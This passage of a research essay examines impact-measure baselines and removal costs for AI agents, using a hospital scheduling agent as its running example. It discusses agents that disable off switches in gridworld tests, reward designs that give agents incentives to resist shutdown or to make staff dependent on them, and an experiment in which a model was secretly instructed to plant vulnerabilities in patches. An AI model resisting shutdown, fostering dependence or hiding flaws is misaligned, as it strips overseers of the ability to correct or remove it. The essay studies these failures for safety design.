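We sometimes want an agent to offset its own effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it then closes the door, it undoes its own action, as the owner would want. Similarly, if agent A reduces dependence by retraining the staff until $V_{\text{off}}$ is back at 300, it returns to the baseline, which is what the penalty is meant to encourage.

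Vika therefore keeps the initial inaction baseline and changes the task reward. Instead of a single payment for rescuing the vase, the agent earns 1 at every step when the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. Breaking the vase would still end the penalty, but it would also end the reward, so the agent keeps the vase as long as the penalty is less than 1 per step. The idea is that designers cannot list everything an agent should not do, but they can be expected to say what its task is meant to achieve. (She also suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, for cases where such a reward is impractical.)

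Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a finished task can have bad side effects. Second, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore those side effects. Third, many tasks are never finished, and the agent earns its reward gradually. Most jobs that a hospital or a water utility would give an agent are of this kind. A hospital, for example, needs a new staff rota every week.

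They also object that the agent keeps earning reward after the task is done, which gives it a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Under the original reward, an agent that had rescued the vase had nothing more to earn. Under the new one, it would lose up to 15 points if it were shut down after step 5. This is awkward for anyone measuring what humans lose when an agent is removed, because the purpose was to make agents easier to remove.

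They suggest using a causal graph, a map of what causes what. The agent should leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase being intact, and be free to undo everything else, such as the open door. They say this works for tasks with a definite goal state and leave other tasks as an open problem. The rule also seems a poor fit for dependence. The hospital's staff forget how to schedule because the agent does it for them, so their forgetting is a consequence of the task, and under this rule the agent should not undo it.

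### When credit for lasting value hides dependence

A one-sided rule on welfare does not count lasting benefits, so agent B has no reason to delete its records. A signed rule counts the difference whether it is positive or negative, so it rewards B for those benefits.

One-sided rules can be too lenient, though. Krakovna and colleagues tested an environment where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents left the switch alone under absolute rules but disabled it under one-sided versions of relative reachability and of attainable utility, a related measure based on other rewards. This is probably because an agent with no off switch can do more than it could in the baseline, and a one-sided rule does not penalise gains. The pattern did not hold in another environment, where interruption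 left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. A rule based on human welfare would measure people's prospects instead of the agent's, but it also would not penalise any gain in the agent's influence that left people no worse off after a switch-off.

With a signed rule, the baseline stops mattering to the agent altogether. If its task reward is $V_{\text{on}}$, its total is

$$V_{\text{on}} - \beta\,(V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}) = V_{\text{on}} + \beta V_{\text{off}} - \beta V_{\text{never}}.$$

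The agent cannot change $V_{\text{never}}$, so the last term is a constant. The agent is therefore rewarded for raising $V_{\text{off}}$ by any available means, including ones nobody asked for.

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave agents extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. With no baseline, the agent in the sushi restaurant took the customer's dish in every episode, because it might be useful later. The interference stopped when they capped the credit for each future task at what would have been possible had the agent done nothing. This cap works much like a one-sided rule. With an approximation of the method that needed less computation, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the cap and 0.05 times with it. They also proved that in a deterministic environment, no behaviour can earn more of the capped reward than following the baseline policy.

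Neither kind of rule deals well with an agent that both does lasting good and creates dependence. Suppose a fourth agent, D, is the same as A except that it also brings the hospital a benefit of 20 a year that continues after D is removed, perhaps by redesigning the wards so that patients wait less. As with A, the staff have forgotten how to schedule. Over three years the extra benefit adds 60 to each of A's figures, so $V_{\text{on}}$ is 450, $V_{\text{off}}$ is 330 and $V_{\text{phase}}$ is 375.

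| Penalty on $V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}$ (before multiplying by *β*) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 30 | −15 | −30 |
| One-sided | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute | 30 | 15 | 30 |

D's dependence loss is −30, so it gets the largest bonus of the three under a signed rule and no penalty under a one-sided rule. An absolute rule gives D the same penalty as A, but for the wrong reason. If D retrained the staff and $V_{\text{off}}$ rose to 360, its penalty would double to 60. If D instead halved the lasting benefit, $V_{\text{off}}$ would fall to 300 and the penalty would disappear, even though the dependence remained.

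The hospital's dependence on D matters for the shutdown problem because managers who switch D off give up 120, as they would with A, and have the same reason to hesitate. The dependence was also avoidable, since the same ward redesign with plain records and trained staff would have left the hospital at 360. Someone who only wants to know whether deployment was a mistake can ignore the dependence, because the hospital is better off for having had D whether it keeps the agent, phases it out or switches it off today. D also meets Carey and Everitt's condition of caution if their neutral level is set at $V_{\text{never}}$.

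It would be worse if an agent learned to exploit this. An agent that gains from being hard to replace could offset the damage with unrelated benefits. A one-sided rule gives it no reason to repair anything once $V_{\text{off}}$ reaches 300. A signed rule rewards repair, but it rewards any other lasting benefit of the same size equally, so the agent will choose whichever is easier.

We can reveal D's dependence by giving the no-agent world the same benefit. Armstrong and Levinstein do something similar to let a low-impact AI be useful. They arrange for another system to produce a random message if the AI is off, then compare only worlds in which the same message came out, so the penalty doesn't cover the AI's output. For D, we would compare the switch-off with a hospital that never had the agent but redesigned its wards anyway. That hospital is worth 360, and the dependence loss is 30 again.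 This works only for benefits that somebody has identified, and it exempts them from scrutiny. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the exempted message can itself be dangerous.

Another way is to truncate before adding up. Krakovna and colleagues write a general family of deviation measures as

$$d = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big),$$

where each *x* is a separate source of value, $w_x$ is its weight, $s'$ is the baseline state and *s* the actual one. With $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, a gain in one source cannot cancel a loss in another. If the hospital treats scheduling and ward design as separate sources with weights of 1, D loses 30 on scheduling, its gain of 60 on ward design counts as zero, and its penalty is 30. The drawback is that the measure also penalises the loss of skills that nobody wants back, such as developing X-ray film by hand. Somebody also has to draw up the list of sources,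 and the sum is misleading if they affect one another.

### Why the estimate gets worse with time

On the day of deployment, $V_{\text{never}}$ is an ordinary forecast of what will happen if the hospital does not deploy the agent. Three years later, estimating it requires first working out how those three years would have gone without the agent, and then forecasting the period being measured from there.

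Without the agent, people would have used those years to improve things. In a toy example, Marklund and colleagues put a person on a 48-by-48 grid, where the state tends to drift towards whatever that person likes best. The no-agent value is about 7.8. It would have been about 4.1 if the starting state had never changed, so nearly half the value comes from what the person does afterwards. They chose the settings more or less arbitrarily, but in practice it is easy to make the mistake of freezing the starting state. Suppose the hospital's schedulers would have kept learning, so that a year without an agent would now be worth 106 instead of 100. $V_{\text{never}}$ is then 318 and agent A's dependence loss is 48. Managers who used the figures from the year before A arrived would put the loss at 30.

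People would also have reacted to the agent's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the gas blocked the signal, the designers would probably just try again. If they succeeded an hour later, the worlds given X and not-X would be almost the same, so the AI would appear to have almost no impact, whatever it went on to do. The dependence loss would instead be too large, because $V_{\text{never}}$ would be close to $V_{\text{on}}$ and the loss from switching off agent A would appear to be the full 120. The designers might also conclude from such an unlikely event that their whole understanding of the world was wrong, and behave erratically.

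The LessWrong post *humans get different counterfactuals* proposes a fix for both reactions. The signal first passes through another barrier, Y, which blocks it 1% of the time. It then reaches X, which blocks it with a tiny probability *ε*. People can see that the AI has not started but cannot tell which barrier stopped it, and they will almost always blame Y, since

$$P(\neg Y \mid \neg Y \text{ or } \neg X) \approx 1 - 100\varepsilon.$$

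If *ε* is one in a million, people will be about 99.99% sure that it was Y. A 1% chance is too ordinary to change anyone's view of the world but large enough to plan for, so they can commit in advance not to try again at once. The AI still compares X with not-X, where people now behave sensibly. A group of hospitals could do something similar by drawing lots to decide which sites go without an agent and agreeing beforehand how long those sites will wait.

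Commitments of this kind expire, and meanwhile other products come onto the market. Suppose a month after deployment the managers are sure that without A they would still be scheduling by hand, so $V_{\text{never}}$ is 300 and the dependence loss is 30. After three years they think there is a 30% chance that they would have bought a rival as good as A and would still be running it, which would make the next three years worth 390. $V_{\text{never}}$ rises to 327 and the loss to 57. Once they put the chance at 90%, the loss is 111. For simplicity, these figures assume that a switch-off would leave the managers equally well off each time. The measured dependence has almost quadrupled because of what other companies sell, even though the agent has done nothing new. Defining the baseline as a world where no AI agent does the job stops the drift, but that world gets harder to describe every year.

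Events unrelated to the agent can also distort the comparison. Suppose an epidemic lowers the value of each of the next three years by 10 in every world. A forecast of $V_{\text{off}}$ made today includes this drop and is 240. If the managers compare it with the $V_{\text{never}}$ of 300 they forecast on the day of deployment, the dependence loss appears to be 60. They need to update that older forecast for the epidemic too, which lowers $V_{\text{never}}$ to 270 and the loss to 30.

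There is some disagreement about whether the comparison world should have the same chance events as the real one. Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself when it doesn't, so they want to compare its behaviour with a world that had the same chance events. In a simulation this means reusing the same random numbers, but they do not know how to do it outside simulations. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, because in a chaotic environment any single imagined history will soon differ from the real one for reasons unrelated to the agent.

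To measure what humans lose when an agent is removed, a reasonable compromise is to hold fixed the large events that the agent clearly did not cause, and to average over the rest. This is easy enough with an epidemic but much harder with a merger, because the hospital might never have agreed to it if the agent had not been running its operating theatres so well. The longer an agent has been in place, the more events like the merger there are.

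## Comparing with the agent switched off now

Comparing an agent that continues with one that its owners switch off today doesn't require anyone to imagine a different past. The hospital has merged in both worlds, and the same rival products are on sale. The removal cost is

$$V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}},$$

and both terms are forecasts that start from the same day.

Naiff and Goel hope that their future inaction baseline, in which the agent takes only no-ops from now on, avoids both interference and offsetting, but it may still allow some offsetting. They note that if an agent compares a whole plan for the next month with a month of doing nothing, the comparison amounts to an initial inaction baseline that starts today. The agent could then have a reason to undo work it does during that month, but not what it did in its first year.

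As with $V_{\text{never}}$, the agent should be absent and not merely idle, so $V_{\text{off}}$ should describe a hospital whose staff know the agent has gone and start drawing up rotas by hand. The agent should also have really stopped. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too, and they warn that switching a system off may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other agents. If a hospital's agent had done this, managers would measure only a small loss from removing it, because other agents would still be doing its work.

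### What cancels and what counts as a cost

Suppose an agent has done some lasting good, worth *L* over the coming period whether or not the agent is there. It also provides a service worth *S*, which ends when the agent does, and it has caused dependence that will cost people *H* if they have to manage without it. Then

$$V_{\text{on}} = V_{\text{never}} + L + S, \qquad V_{\text{off}} = V_{\text{never}} + L - H,$$

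and the difference between them is $S + H$. The lasting good appears in both worlds and cancels.

This comparison shows the dependence on agent D, which redesigned the hospital's wards. When we compared a switch-off with a world that never had the agent, D's lasting benefit of 60 hid that dependence. Here the 60 is in both $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$, so it cancels and the loss is 120, the same as for agent A. D also can't lower its penalty by spoiling the wards. If it halved the benefit, both values would fall by 30 and the penalty wouldn't change.

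Some things that remain after the agent is switched off don't fully cancel out. Agent B's plain records and trained staff are worth little while B does the scheduling but a good deal once B is gone, so they raise $V_{\text{off}}$ more than $V_{\text{on}}$ and reduce the measured loss. Sensors that only the agent can read would add their whole value to the loss, because they would still be on the walls after a switch-off but nobody could use them.

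This comparison can't separate *S* from *H* because it measures only their sum. For example, a hypothetical agent E is worth 140 a year and would leave the hospital at exactly 300 if it were removed. The loss from removing it is 420 − 300 = 120, all of it service. Removing agent A causes the same loss, but 30 of that is damage. A penalty on the total is the same for both agents, and still ranks the useless agent C above them.

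### Does the task reward make up for this?

An obvious reply is that agents also earn a reward for their work, so a penalty on useful service only takes back part of what the service has earned. If the task reward is $V_{\text{on}}$ itself, the agent's total is

$$V_{\text{on}} - \beta\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) = (1-\beta)\,V_{\text{on}} + \beta\,V_{\text{off}}.$$

With *β* below 1, this is a weighted average of how people do with the agent and how they would do without it, which seems sensible to maximise. At *β* = 1, the agent's current service has no weight. Above 1, the agent scores higher by being less useful.

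| Total reward | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.5 | 330 | 352.5 | 300 | 390 |
| *β* = 1 | 270 | 315 | 300 | 330 |
| *β* = 1.5 | 210 | 277.5 | 300 | 270 |

A small *β* can be enough to change behaviour. Suppose agent A could retrain the staff, which would raise $V_{\text{off}}$ from 270 to 300 but take time away from scheduling and lower $V_{\text{on}}$ from 390 to 370. Its total would change by 30*β* − 20(1 − *β*), which is positive once *β* exceeds 0.4. On these assumptions the reply succeeds, because any value between 0.4 and 1 would lead A to retrain the staff and still leave it better off than C.

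These assumptions are generous, though, because a real task reward rarely covers all of human welfare. Lindner and colleagues point out that for all but simple tasks, designers cannot assign a reward to every consequence, so the consequences they leave out earn nothing. Suppose the hospital rewards its agent for filling operating slots, and the agent also warns managers when a nurse has worked too many nights. The warnings are worth 10 a year and would stop if the agent were switched off. They earn no reward and add 30*β* to the penalty over three years, so the agent scores higher if it stops giving them, however small *β* is.

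Raising the task reward doesn't help with this, and it weakens the penalty in cases where it was working. If the reward is *k* times $V_{\text{on}}$, the total becomes $(k-\beta)V_{\text{on}} + \beta V_{\text{off}}$. With *k* = 3 and *β* = 0.5, the agent would give up as many as five units of $V_{\text{off}}$ to gain one unit of $V_{\text{on}}$, and agent A would no longer retrain anybody.

### The right figure for a decision today

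For the managers, mixing service with damage is not a fault, because they, like the town with its water utility, have to live with the whole loss, whoever caused it, and cannot choose $V_{\text{never}}$. Knowing that the staff would not have forgotten how to schedule without A might help the managers decide whether to sue the supplier or buy another agent of the same kind, but not whether to keep this one. Agent B's past successes are also irrelevant to whether to keep it, except for any effects that remain.

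The vigilant human in Carey and Everitt's model makes the same comparison. The comparison works only if $V_{\text{on}}$ includes the chance that the agent does serious harm. Suppose the hospital's agent has a probability *p* of failing so badly that the next three years are worth nothing, and that switching it off now would prevent this. With agent A, $V_{\text{on}}$ becomes 390(1 − *p*), and the managers should switch it off if *p* is above 31%. With B, the threshold is 19%. The threshold would be 23% for an equally useful agent that would leave the hospital at 300.

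So A's dependence raises the risk that the managers should accept from 23% to 31%. They would be right to accept the higher risk, since by then doing so is the better of their two options.

Waiting can increase the loss from removal further. If the staff keep forgetting, and each year of delay lowers the total $V_{\text{off}}$ over the following three years by 10, then a loss of 120 from removing the agent today will become 130 next year and 140 the year after. Managers who compare only "on" with "off" could decide correctly every January and still end up with an agent that they can never remove without an unacceptable loss. They can avoid this by treating "switch it off next year" as a separate option with its own forecast.

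A large loss on removal also does not show that an agent is good to have. Carey and Everitt examine *non-obstruction*, a property that Alex Turner, a researcher on impact measures, had proposed as a reason for wanting agents that accept correction. An agent is non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as they would with it shut down, and would still do so if they changed their minds about what they wanted. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has this property, for every change of mind that leaves the human vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. But because the comparison is with shutdown, an agent can meet the definition by making shutdown worse, as with the human who is at −5 and would be at −20 after a switch-off. Only the caution condition rules out that case.

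### When switching off is dangerous

A baseline should describe something safe, but doing nothing is often unsafe. Lindner and colleagues note that a cleaning robot can stop at any moment without harm, but their car on the highway crashes under this baseline, as it did under the initial inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that needs a sequence of actions and suffers from sudden interruption.

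An ordinary impact penalty with an absolute rule would treat keeping the car on the road as an enormous impact, because the car would crash if the agent were switched off. For removal cost, the crash is a correct answer to what happens if somebody cuts the power, but that may be the wrong question. Suppose finishing the journey is worth 10 to the passenger, a crash −1,000, and being left at the roadside −5. The removal cost is 1,010 if "off" means that the controls go dead, and 15 if it means that the car pulls over first.

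Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use that as the baseline instead of inaction. They add that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for tasks of continuous control as an open problem. Carey and Everitt, whose example is a system in charge of an electricity network, say that a shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence and return control to the user responsibly. (A phase-out on a fixed schedule is one way to soften the switch-off.)

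But the agent itself has to carry out the safe stop, and someone who wants to remove a driving agent because it has started to behave strangely may not trust it to find the hard shoulder. For that person the relevant figure is 1,010, and the car's makers ought to know it even if they expect never to need it.

A well-behaved agent could also reduce this figure. If an AI driver were penalised for the harm a sudden power cut would do, it would go more slowly, leave longer gaps and stay near the side of the road. The requirement that an impact measure be *shutdown-safe* is meant to produce this kind of behaviour. A shutdown-safe measure penalises any plan that would have a large impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. Without this requirement, an agent could choose plans that are harmless only if it finishes them, and people would be reluctant to interrupt it. A single failed step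 in such a plan can also do the same damage as a shutdown.

The requirement affects when to measure $V_{\text{off}}$. Suppose agent B moves the hospital's rota to a new system over a weekend. If it deletes the old files on Saturday and writes the new ones on Sunday, $V_{\text{off}}$ is 315 on Friday, perhaps 250 on Saturday night, and 315 again on Monday. A weekly check would miss the drop. If B writes the new files before deleting the old ones, $V_{\text{off}}$ never falls, and a penalty calculated at every step would favour this order. A penalty on dependence loss would favour it too, because dependence loss also contains $V_{\text{off}}$. The example therefore supports frequent measurement more than it supports any one reference world.

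### When the baseline is an agent that keeps running

A penalty for what humans lose when the agent is removed can discourage the agent from making them dependent on it or encourage it to resist shutdown, depending on when the penalty is applied. In the comments on Vika's post, another reader wondered about comparing each outcome with the current state of the world. Turner replied that he liked the idea a lot but that it gives the agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. In the current state the agent is running and able to stay on, so letting somebody switch it off would count as a very large change. This is true under Turner's own measure, attainable utility, because an agent that is off can't pursue any goals.

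The result is similar for human welfare. If the baseline is the world where the agent stays on, an agent that accepts shutdown lowers human welfare from $V_{\text{on}}$ to $V_{\text{off}}$, and its penalty is *β* times that loss. The penalty for obeying would be 120*β* for agent A and 75*β* for agent B, so the agent that people depend on most would have the strongest reason to refuse.

To avoid this, designers should apply the penalty whenever the agent is running, whether or not anybody has asked it to stop, and apply none for the shutdown itself. A can then reduce its penalty by making itself easier to replace, but not by staying on. If *β* were above 3.25, A's penalties would exceed its task reward of 390, and it would do better to switch itself off if being off earned it nothing. That failure is much less alarming, but the hospital would not get the work it paid for.

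### Why formal models give "off" a value of zero

Some of the best-known models of shutdown leave out what people lose when an agent is removed, because they fix the value of being off in advance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can take an action worth $U_a$ to the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. The paper sets the utility of being off to zero "without loss of generality".

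A rational person allows the action if $U_a$ is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person will block the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U_a$ could be either positive or negative.

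The result doesn't depend on setting the value of being off to zero. If being off were worth *k*, the human would allow the action when $U_a$ was at least *k*, and subtracting *k* from every payoff would recover the original game, with the same choices. But this works only because *k* is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the human is at −5 again, but the agent can keep or remove the manual controls before the game begins.

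| | Manual controls kept | Manual controls removed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "off" | 0 | −20 |
| Value of leaving the agent on | −5 | −5 |
| What a rational person does | Switches it off | Leaves it on |
| What the person ends up with | 0 | −5 |
| Value of "on" if "off" is reset to zero | −5 | 15 |

Removing the controls leaves the person 5 worse off. But someone who modelled each situation separately, and set "off" to zero in both, would conclude that the agent without manual controls was worth 15 and that the agent with them made the person worse off. Both situations need the same zero, fixed before the agent has done anything.

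A robot that really did maximise the person's utility, as in the original game, would have no reason to remove the controls. But the off switch is needed for agents whose goals are different or mistaken, and those agents might remove the controls.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) partly allow for a variable "off". The person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the value of being off, $u_o(S)$, can depend on the state *S*. In their main example, an AI has code for deleting some files. It knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and the person knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth 3 if the code and the system are both old, and 5 if both are new. Running old code on the new system is worth −1. Running new code on the old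 system crashes the computer and is worth −5. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the AI always waits for permission, a person with the old system should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. The pair's expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. Even a perfectly cooperative AI can therefore have a reason to bypass the switch.

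The value of "off" also affects this example, although Garber and colleagues don't pursue it. Suppose the disk is nearly full, so that leaving the files in place is worth −2 instead of 0. If the AI always waits, the person with the old system will now let the code run and accept an even chance of a crash, because running it is worth −1 on average. The switch still works, but the person no longer uses it. If the AI had filled the disk, this would be a small case of dependence. The model can't represent that, because the state is drawn at random before anyone moves and the game lasts a single step.

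*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) translates Carey and Everitt's conditions into this setting, but drops the dependence of caution on the agent's policy. Caution becomes the requirement that $u_o(S)$ be at least zero on average over the states that chance might draw, which holds or fails before the agent acts. In Carey and Everitt's version, the average depends on the agent's policy, so an agent that removes the manual controls can violate the condition.

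A longer game gives the agent time to make itself indispensable, but this cannot affect the baseline if the value of shutdown is fixed. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI that chooses at every step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. In a variant where the human's only remedy is to shut the AI down, shutdown is worth zero to both of them, at whatever step and in whatever state it happens. The AI's earlier conduct can therefore change what the human would gain from leaving it on, but not what they would have without it. Overman and Bayati also trained language models to play both roles on simulated office and household tasks. In one task, which involves giving guests access to a smart lock, full success is worth 30 and halting is worth 6, which is more realistic than zero but still constant.

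The loss from removing the agent does appear in a remark about one of Overman and Bayati's theorems, which limits how much oversight can reduce task performance. If each correction loses at most *ε*, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where *γ* is the discount the model applies to each later step. They note that when the correction is a shutdown, the limit holds only if shutting down is at most *ε* worse than carrying on. Measured in task performance, this means $V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}$ must be at most *ε* wherever the human uses the switch. An agent that has made itself indispensable violates this condition. To represent such an agent, the game would need a value of "off" that depends on the state at shutdown, so that a hospital whose agent had printed the rota would be better off than one whose agent had deleted it.

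## Scoring each action against doing nothing

The comparisons so far give one figure for everything an agent has done before its possible removal. In training, scoring one action at a time is often more useful. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The actual state and the baseline both include the agent's earlier work, so the agent is penalized for each effect only once, at the step when it causes that effect. An agent that has rescued the vase from the conveyor belt therefore gains nothing by putting it back.

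This baseline is also easier to estimate than the initial inaction baseline because it needs only the state just before the action and a forecast of what follows.

### Forecasting what one action does

Many harmful actions change very little at first. Suppose the hospital's agent cancels a refresher course in manual scheduling that was due next month. The next day, the hospital looks the same as it would if the agent had done nothing. By the time the course would have started, the baseline no longer includes it, because doing nothing at that point would not bring it back. Comparing the hospital with this baseline immediately after each action would therefore never detect the loss.

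*Inaction rollouts*, which forecast what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards, solve this problem. The penalty for an action then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Forecast what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing more.
2. Forecast what happens if it does nothing at this step either.
3. Measure how far the two forecasts differ.

The course takes place in the second forecast but not in the first, so the agent incurs the penalty on the day it cancels.

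Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare the two forecasts at a single later time. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, this misses anything that happens after that time. They average over all later steps instead, and for each source of value *x* they calculate

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big),$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state *k* steps into the rollout, and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

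### The attainable-utility penalty

Turner and colleagues start from the worry that designers will give an agent the wrong reward and want to correct it later. If the agent has wrecked expensive equipment by then, the correction comes too late. But wrecked equipment gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. They therefore penalise an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other rewards, $R_1$ to $R_n$, which they call auxiliary:

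$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to collect of reward *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that reward as well as possible, and ∅ is the no-op. The agent's total reward for the action is

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where *λ* does the job of *β* in the general formula. Dividing by the sum stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Those rewards don't have to resemble anything people want. In the experiments, as few as five randomly generated ones were enough.

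Without rollouts, this formula can badly understate an effect. Suppose an off switch will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps, and one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. Disabling the switch now lets the agent stay on forever, but if it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its ability to stay on is almost the same. With *γ* at 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. With a rollout, the alternative would be shutdown, and the penalty would be 250.

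### From the agent's abilities to people's losses

Attainable utility measures what the agent can do, so it would probably miss most human dependence on the agent. When a hospital's staff forget how to schedule, the agent can still achieve everything it could before. Turner similarly says in the comments on Vika's post that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect the penalty.

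We can keep the stepwise comparison and replace the agent's prospects with people's. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Krakovna and colleagues do this, but it is a small step. Let $s_a$ be the state after an action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after a no-op. The change in dependence loss is

$$\big(V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}(s_a)\big) - \big(V_{\text{never}} - V_{\text{off}}(s_\varnothing)\big) = V_{\text{off}}(s_\varnothing) - V_{\text{off}}(s_a).$$

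$V_{\text{never}}$ cancels, so nobody has to imagine a hospital that never had the agent. The value of the agent's current service doesn't appear either. Because $V_{\text{off}}$ is a forecast of life without the agent, it includes delayed effects, as a rollout would.

Scoring actions separately also reveals the hospital's dependence on agent D, which D's redesign of the wards had hidden. Suppose D raises $V_{\text{off}}$ by 60 when it redesigns the wards and lowers it by 30 when it moves the rota into a format that nobody else can read. A one-sided rule gives the first action no penalty and the second a penalty of 30. The dependence would stay hidden only if D made both changes in a single action.

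### Five tests in small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the attainable-utility penalty in five grid worlds. In each one, the agent could earn 1 point for its task, and the researchers deducted 2 points from a score hidden from the agent if it caused a particular side effect.

- In *Options*, the agent can push a crate into a corner and cannot get it out again.
- In *Damage*, a person paces back and forth in the agent's way.
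- In *Correction*, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch.
- In *Offset*, the agent earns its point by rescuing a vase, and can then put it back on the belt.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

The agent in *Correction* cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is a shutdown with the task unfinished.

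The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, and the penalty used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility with stepwise baseline, absolute rule and rollouts | None |
| Same, with initial inaction baseline | Offset |
| Same, with starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
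| Same, but counting only decreases | Correction |
| Attainable utility learned without a model, so no rollouts | Correction |
| Relative reachability with initial inaction baseline, counting only decreases | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The version without rollouts left the off switch alone only when *λ* was above 1, but at that weight no agent would finish an ordinary task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and sets every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent earns 1 − *λ*, which is negative.

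The decrease-only version ignores gains in what an agent can do, so it disabled the off switch, as agents with one-sided rules did in Krakovna and colleagues' test. Turner and colleagues treat this as a reason for an absolute rule. The argument is weaker for a penalty on dependence loss, because disabling an off switch makes the agent more capable but also makes it harder for people to remove, and they might have to cut the power to a whole building. If $V_{\text{off}}$ includes what people lose in carrying out the removal, disabling the switch lowers $V_{\text{off}}$, and a one-sided rule penalises the agent. An estimate that assumes the switch works would leave out this drop.

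### What newer tests on language-model agents cover

The gridworld evidence for the stepwise baseline dates from 2018 to 2020. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that the penalty also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. These environments are still very different from the company software that an agent might work in.

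The closest recent test is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from a panel of weaker models, and the no-op with any cautious default action $a_0$:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|.$$

The weight on this penalty rises after each harmful outcome and falls after each safe one, so the long-run rate of harm settles near a target. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The default was the lowest-effort patch. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of issues but delivered a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases. With a target of 5%, the method delivered a vulnerability in 5.0%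 of cases and solved 14.3% of issues, only slightly more than the 12.0% the default patches solved.

Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the default action. With a target of 10%, the rate of vulnerable patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. The weight adjusts itself until the rate is close to the target, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the baseline doesn't matter. They also ran a gridworld comparison in which the risk of harm changed with the seasons, and argue that a fixed weight cannot suit every season. The method is hard to apply to dependence because it has to observe harm to adjust, and a hospital finds out how much it depends on its agent only when the agent is gone.

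Other recent benchmarks compare an agent's actions with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed the changes that each request permitted. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents averaged more than 95.1% task accuracy but completed only 37.0% of tasks safely.

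For most side effects, what the user authorised is a sensible baseline. A user who asks for a reply to an email doesn't want the reply to count as impact, but it would count if the baseline were doing nothing. However, people can authorise every step towards their own dependence. The hospital asked its agent to draw up the rotas, and each rota was within the agent's instructions. None of these studies tests whether a language-model agent undoes its own work to reduce a penalty or makes itself harder to replace.

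### Paying for damage and being paid for repair

With the stepwise baseline, the total penalty depends heavily on whether it counts gains, losses or both. Suppose a hospital's agent takes three actions that each add 10 to the dependence loss and then retrains some of the staff, which removes 10.

| Action | Loss after doing nothing | Loss after acting | Absolute | One-sided | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
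| Moves the rota to a private format | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
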